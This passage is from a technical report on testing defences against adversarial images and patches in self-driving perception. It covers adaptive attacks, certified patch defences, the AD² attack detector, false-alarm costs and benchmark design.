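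Existing attacks work against the protections that were available when the attacks were designed. Carlini and colleagues warn that such attacks, run with their default settings, may fail against a new protection even if it is weak. A tester therefore needs an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that the adversary constructs after the protection is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the designers then change the protection, the tester needs a new attack.

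Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated 13 published defences, although most of their designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all 13. *IAP* (2025) tested a new, nearly invisible patch against Segment and Complete, a defence that finds and removes patches. The new patch succeeded every time, while the other patch attacks in the comparison succeeded at most 11.6% of the time.

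An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Protection A blanks out any part of the image with unusually sharp edges, since printed patterns tend to have them. Protection B covers different parts of the image in turn and keeps any stop sign the detector finds in at least one version. A tester has ten doctored signs from earlier studies and simulates 100 approaches to each. The tester then runs a separate search of 500 drives against each protection, and tries the most dangerous sign from each search on 100 fresh approaches with both protections.

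| Signs | Car runs the line with A | Car runs the line with B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fixed signs, average | 5% | 15% |
| Worst sign from the search against A | 90% | 10% |
| Worst sign from the search against B | 8% | 30% |

Protection A looks three times as safe as B on the fixed signs, but only because whoever made them had no reason to soften the edges of the pattern. The search against A soon tries softer edges, and the worst known violation rate is then 90% for A and 30% for B. Reusing the signs found against B wouldn't have exposed this weakness in A. Retesting the worst signs on fresh approaches matters too, because the worst of many noisy results tends to overstate the true violation rate.

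Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison. Carlini and colleagues point out that a protection can make gradient-based attacks fail without removing any of the dangerous inputs. If protection A hides the gradients that an attack follows and protection B doesn't, the same attack will make A look stronger. The tester should then attack A with a method that needs only the score, not its gradients.

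### What each kind of protection assumes

Protections that cross-check sensors assume that an adversary cannot alter all of them consistently. Radar can help expose hidden or false vehicles, but it cannot read a stop sign.

Other protections are meant to detect attacked frames or patches within a frame. They rely on future attacks leaving the same traces as the attacks their designers studied.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. During training, an attack alters each image x by the most harmful δ it can find within a limit, and the model learns from the altered image:

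minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for its error. The model may remain vulnerable to attacks that differ from those in training. For detectors the method is also expensive. *IPG* (2025) notes that a patch can go in so many places that generating a new one at every training step is impractical.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation this training needs. The method places a patch at random on each object, divides it into squares and keeps the half where changes affect the error most. It also adds a faint perturbation of at most 4/255 to the whole image. One backward pass computes the gradients for both the attack and the model's update, so training takes about as much computation as usual.

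The resulting Faster R-CNN detected people with an average precision of 60.2% and 56.4% against two kinds of adversarial clothing that were not used in training. On the first kind, this was 29.7 points better than earlier defences. Training on patches alone worked poorly against clothing, and doubling the patch size made the detector less robust. The results concern people, so they don't show how well the method would protect stop signs.

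Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. The proof covers adaptive attacks, but not attacks that exceed the limit.

Denoised smoothing, the certified defence that MITRE was trying to adapt, adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a denoising network, classifies the results and takes a majority vote. If a share p of the copies would get the winning label and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

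R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.58. Turning one white pixel black is a change of √3, or about 1.7. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes spread across the image but not even the smallest sticker.

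### A certified defence against patches

Certified patch defences instead allow any change at all within a small area. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, built one for detectors, to stop a single patch from hiding an object:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, blank out one side and then the other, which gives 120 masked images.
2. Run an ordinary detector on the original image and on all the masked ones.
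3. Discard a box from a masked image if a box with the same label in the original image covers more than 60% of it.
4. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap heavily, and add them to the boxes from the original image.

Some of the masks hide the patch completely, so the detector's output on those images is the same whatever the adversary prints. If enough of the stop sign remains visible in one of those images, the detector finds the sign.

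An adversary could try to exploit step 3 by creating a false box in the original image, so that the system discards the genuine one. But the false box must have the same label and cover more than 60% of the genuine box. If the genuine box covers the left half of the sign, the false one must cover more than 0.6 × 50% = 30% of the sign, so the system still reports a stop sign there. The false box could also fill the whole image, in which case the planner would receive the stop sign's label but not its location.

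To certify an object, the tester checks that for every possible patch position, some mask hides the patch and still yields a good enough box. The table gives the share of objects that Xiang and colleagues could certify against a square patch covering 1% of the image. They tested the detector YOLOR on two collections of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO, with settings at which it finds 80% of the objects in unaltered VOC images and 60% in unaltered COCO images.

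| Position of the patch | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| Overlapping the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

The last row applies to a sticker on a sign, and its figures are low. They are also a poor guide to distant signs. A sign 50 pixels high fills less than 0.2% of a 900 × 1600 image, so a patch covering 1% of the image could hide it entirely from any detector. An adversary limited to a small sticker is much less powerful than the one in this test. The certificate also doesn't cover false objects, which may become easier to create because the system keeps boxes from 120 extra images.

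Certified results for traffic signs are newer, but they concern classifiers, not detectors. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (November 2026), Saxena, Verma and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of the image with one or two of 36 square masks. It certifies a sign if the classifier labels it correctly under all 666 combinations.

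With an ordinary classifier, PatchCleanser certified at most 4.8% of German traffic signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The masks often hid the symbol in the middle, and the 30, 50 and 80 km/h signs look alike without their digits. Training the classifier on masked signs raised the certified share to 60.0%. The defended classifier was right on 93.7% of unaltered signs, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary classifier with no defence.

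This kind of certificate requires the unaltered image and the correct label, so a tester can compute it but a car on the road cannot. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already contain a patch. For general image classifiers, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved on PatchCleanser's certified accuracy by up to 13.4 points with a different set of masks.

### AD² and an attacker who does not adapt

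In *AD²*, a February 2026 study, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues attacked two end-to-end planners, TransFuser and Interfuser, in closed loop and then built a detector for the attacks. The planners drove a 1,130 m route in CARLA with heavy traffic. The attacks altered only the camera images. One blurred them, as sound waves can when they disturb a camera's stabiliser. Another added faint patterns that cause false detections of objects, and a third added coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference.

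The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60.

| Attack | TransFuser, every frame | TransFuser, every 4th frame | Interfuser, every frame | Interfuser, every 4th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18 | 1.5 | 26 |
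| Ghost objects, pixel limit 4 | 23 | 1.1 | 70 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, pixel limit 8 | 5.4 | 22 | 50 | 35 |
| Interference, low | 13 | 13 | 70 | 100 |
| Interference, medium | 70 | 100 | 100 | 42 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100 | 60 | 13 |

Without an attack, TransFuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74. Continuous blur clearly ruins both planners. The other results are erratic, probably because each score seems to come from a single drive on a single route. Strong interference in every frame stopped TransFuser after about 3 m, but the same interference in every fourth frame didn't change its score. Interfuser did better under some attacks than without one because it drove so cautiously in the clean run that it ran out of time. The claim that two altered frames a second can destabilise a planner needs more drives to support it.

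The detector is a small neural network that receives images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. One part compares the cameras with each other and another compares the two moments. The detector labels each sample as normal or as one of the three attacks. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds for each. An older detector, CyberDet, was 98.1% accurate.

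The detector's perfect accuracy comes from a fixed test set with the same three attacks used in training. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers knew nothing of the detector, and so did not adapt to it, but argue that adapting would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That argument is reasonable for blur and interference, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally and could optimise against a copy of the detector. The team also never connected the detector to a planner, so it is unknown whether an alert would have improved any of these scores.

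### Counting the costs

A protection that always alerts never misses an attack, so a comparison has to include false alarms. The AD² detector raised none in 1,780 normal samples. By the 3/n rule, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17%, which at 20 frames a second is about one false alarm every 30 seconds. The samples came from one route and were not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

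*DetectorGuard* (2021), an earlier certified defence, checks a detector against a robust classifier and raises an alert when they disagree. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it raised false alarms on 1.4% to 5.2% of ordinary photographs. At 20 frames per second, even 1.4% would mean about 1,000 false alarms per hour of driving. Waiting for six alerts in a row would remove many of them, but the wait would take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 4 m. If each alert hands control to the driver, people will probably switch the system off.

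A fair way to compare alarms is to set them all to the same false-alarm rate before searching for attacks. At 20 frames per second, a rate of one needless handover in ten hours is one in 720,000 frames. Confirming with 95% confidence that an alarm's rate is no higher than this takes about 30 hours of driving without a false alarm.

Protections that never alert can also reduce accuracy and add delay. ObjectSeeker lowered YOLOR's average precision on unaltered images from 94.3% to 92.9% on VOC. It needs about 120 times the computation of the detector alone, though Xiang and colleagues cut its running time to 40 milliseconds per image with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. PAD, an uncertified defence that finds and removes patches, takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 400 m.

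### The case for fixed benchmarks

Fixed test sets take few resources to run, and another laboratory can repeat the test exactly. Without them, each team picks its own attacks, patch sizes and settings, and nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a better protection. Li, Liu and colleagues similarly argue for standard driving scenarios, with scores for both the detector and the whole drive.

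*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces the largest such test for patches, with 94 patches in 94,000 images, and tests 11 defences on it. The table shows average precision in detecting people for four of the defences, averaged over 11 detectors. The clean results come from the paper's supplement.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Fixed patches | Adaptive attacks |
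|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 30.7% | not applicable |
| Segment and Complete | 92.7% | 60.9% | Easily bypass it |
| PAD | 91.4% | 76.1% | Have little effect |
| NutNet | 89.4% | 76.5% | Affect it more than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | 86.6% | 56.2% | Affect it less than NutNet |

NutNet is 20 points ahead of DIFFender on the fixed patches but more vulnerable to an attack designed against it. Zheng and colleagues optimised their patches against the undefended detectors, although they call them a worst case. The ranking of two defences can also change from one fixed set of patches to another. For example, the defence Adyolo beats the defence Jedi by 67% to 63% on one type of square patch, but loses by 61% to 69% on circular ones.

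The adaptive results should also be treated with caution. PAD provides no usable gradients, so Zheng and colleagues attacked it indirectly, by making patches blend into their surroundings. PAD's result may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust defence. For five other defences, they reused the adaptive attacks from the papers that introduced those defences, a kind of test that Tramèr and colleagues found incomplete.

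In a separate test with a single patch and YOLOv3, the certified defence ObjectSeeker reached 69%, while NutNet, which is not certified, reached 87%. Certified defences can score lower against known attacks, even though only they provide any guarantee against unknown ones.

### Combining the two approaches

A benchmark can fix the procedure instead of the examples. AutoAttack, for instance, uses the same set of attack algorithms to generate new examples against each defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) instead searched automatically for an attack suited to each of 24 defences. This search found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten defences, and did about as well or better on the other 14. The standard procedure was therefore often good enough, but nobody could have known in advance which defences needed a tailored attack.

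A fair comparison of two planner protections could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before testing, fix the threat, the safety property, the search budget and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.
2. Run both protections on a shared set of ordinary drives and known attacks. This can rule out a weak protection cheaply, but it can't approve a strong one.
3. Run the same automated search several times against each protection, and against an unprotected car as a control.
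4. Give experts full knowledge of each protection and equal time to defeat it.
5. Try every successful disturbance on both protections, and score each protection by its worst result on fresh drives.
6. Add the new disturbances to the shared set.

Step 5 should combine attacks scene by scene, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. If one attack defeats a protection in half the scenes and another defeats it in the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an adversary who can choose between them always succeeds.

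Step 4 is the hardest to reproduce, because two experts rarely find the same attack. Publishing each successful attack as code, with the number of drives and hours of work it took, would let another laboratory check the result and start its own search from that attack.
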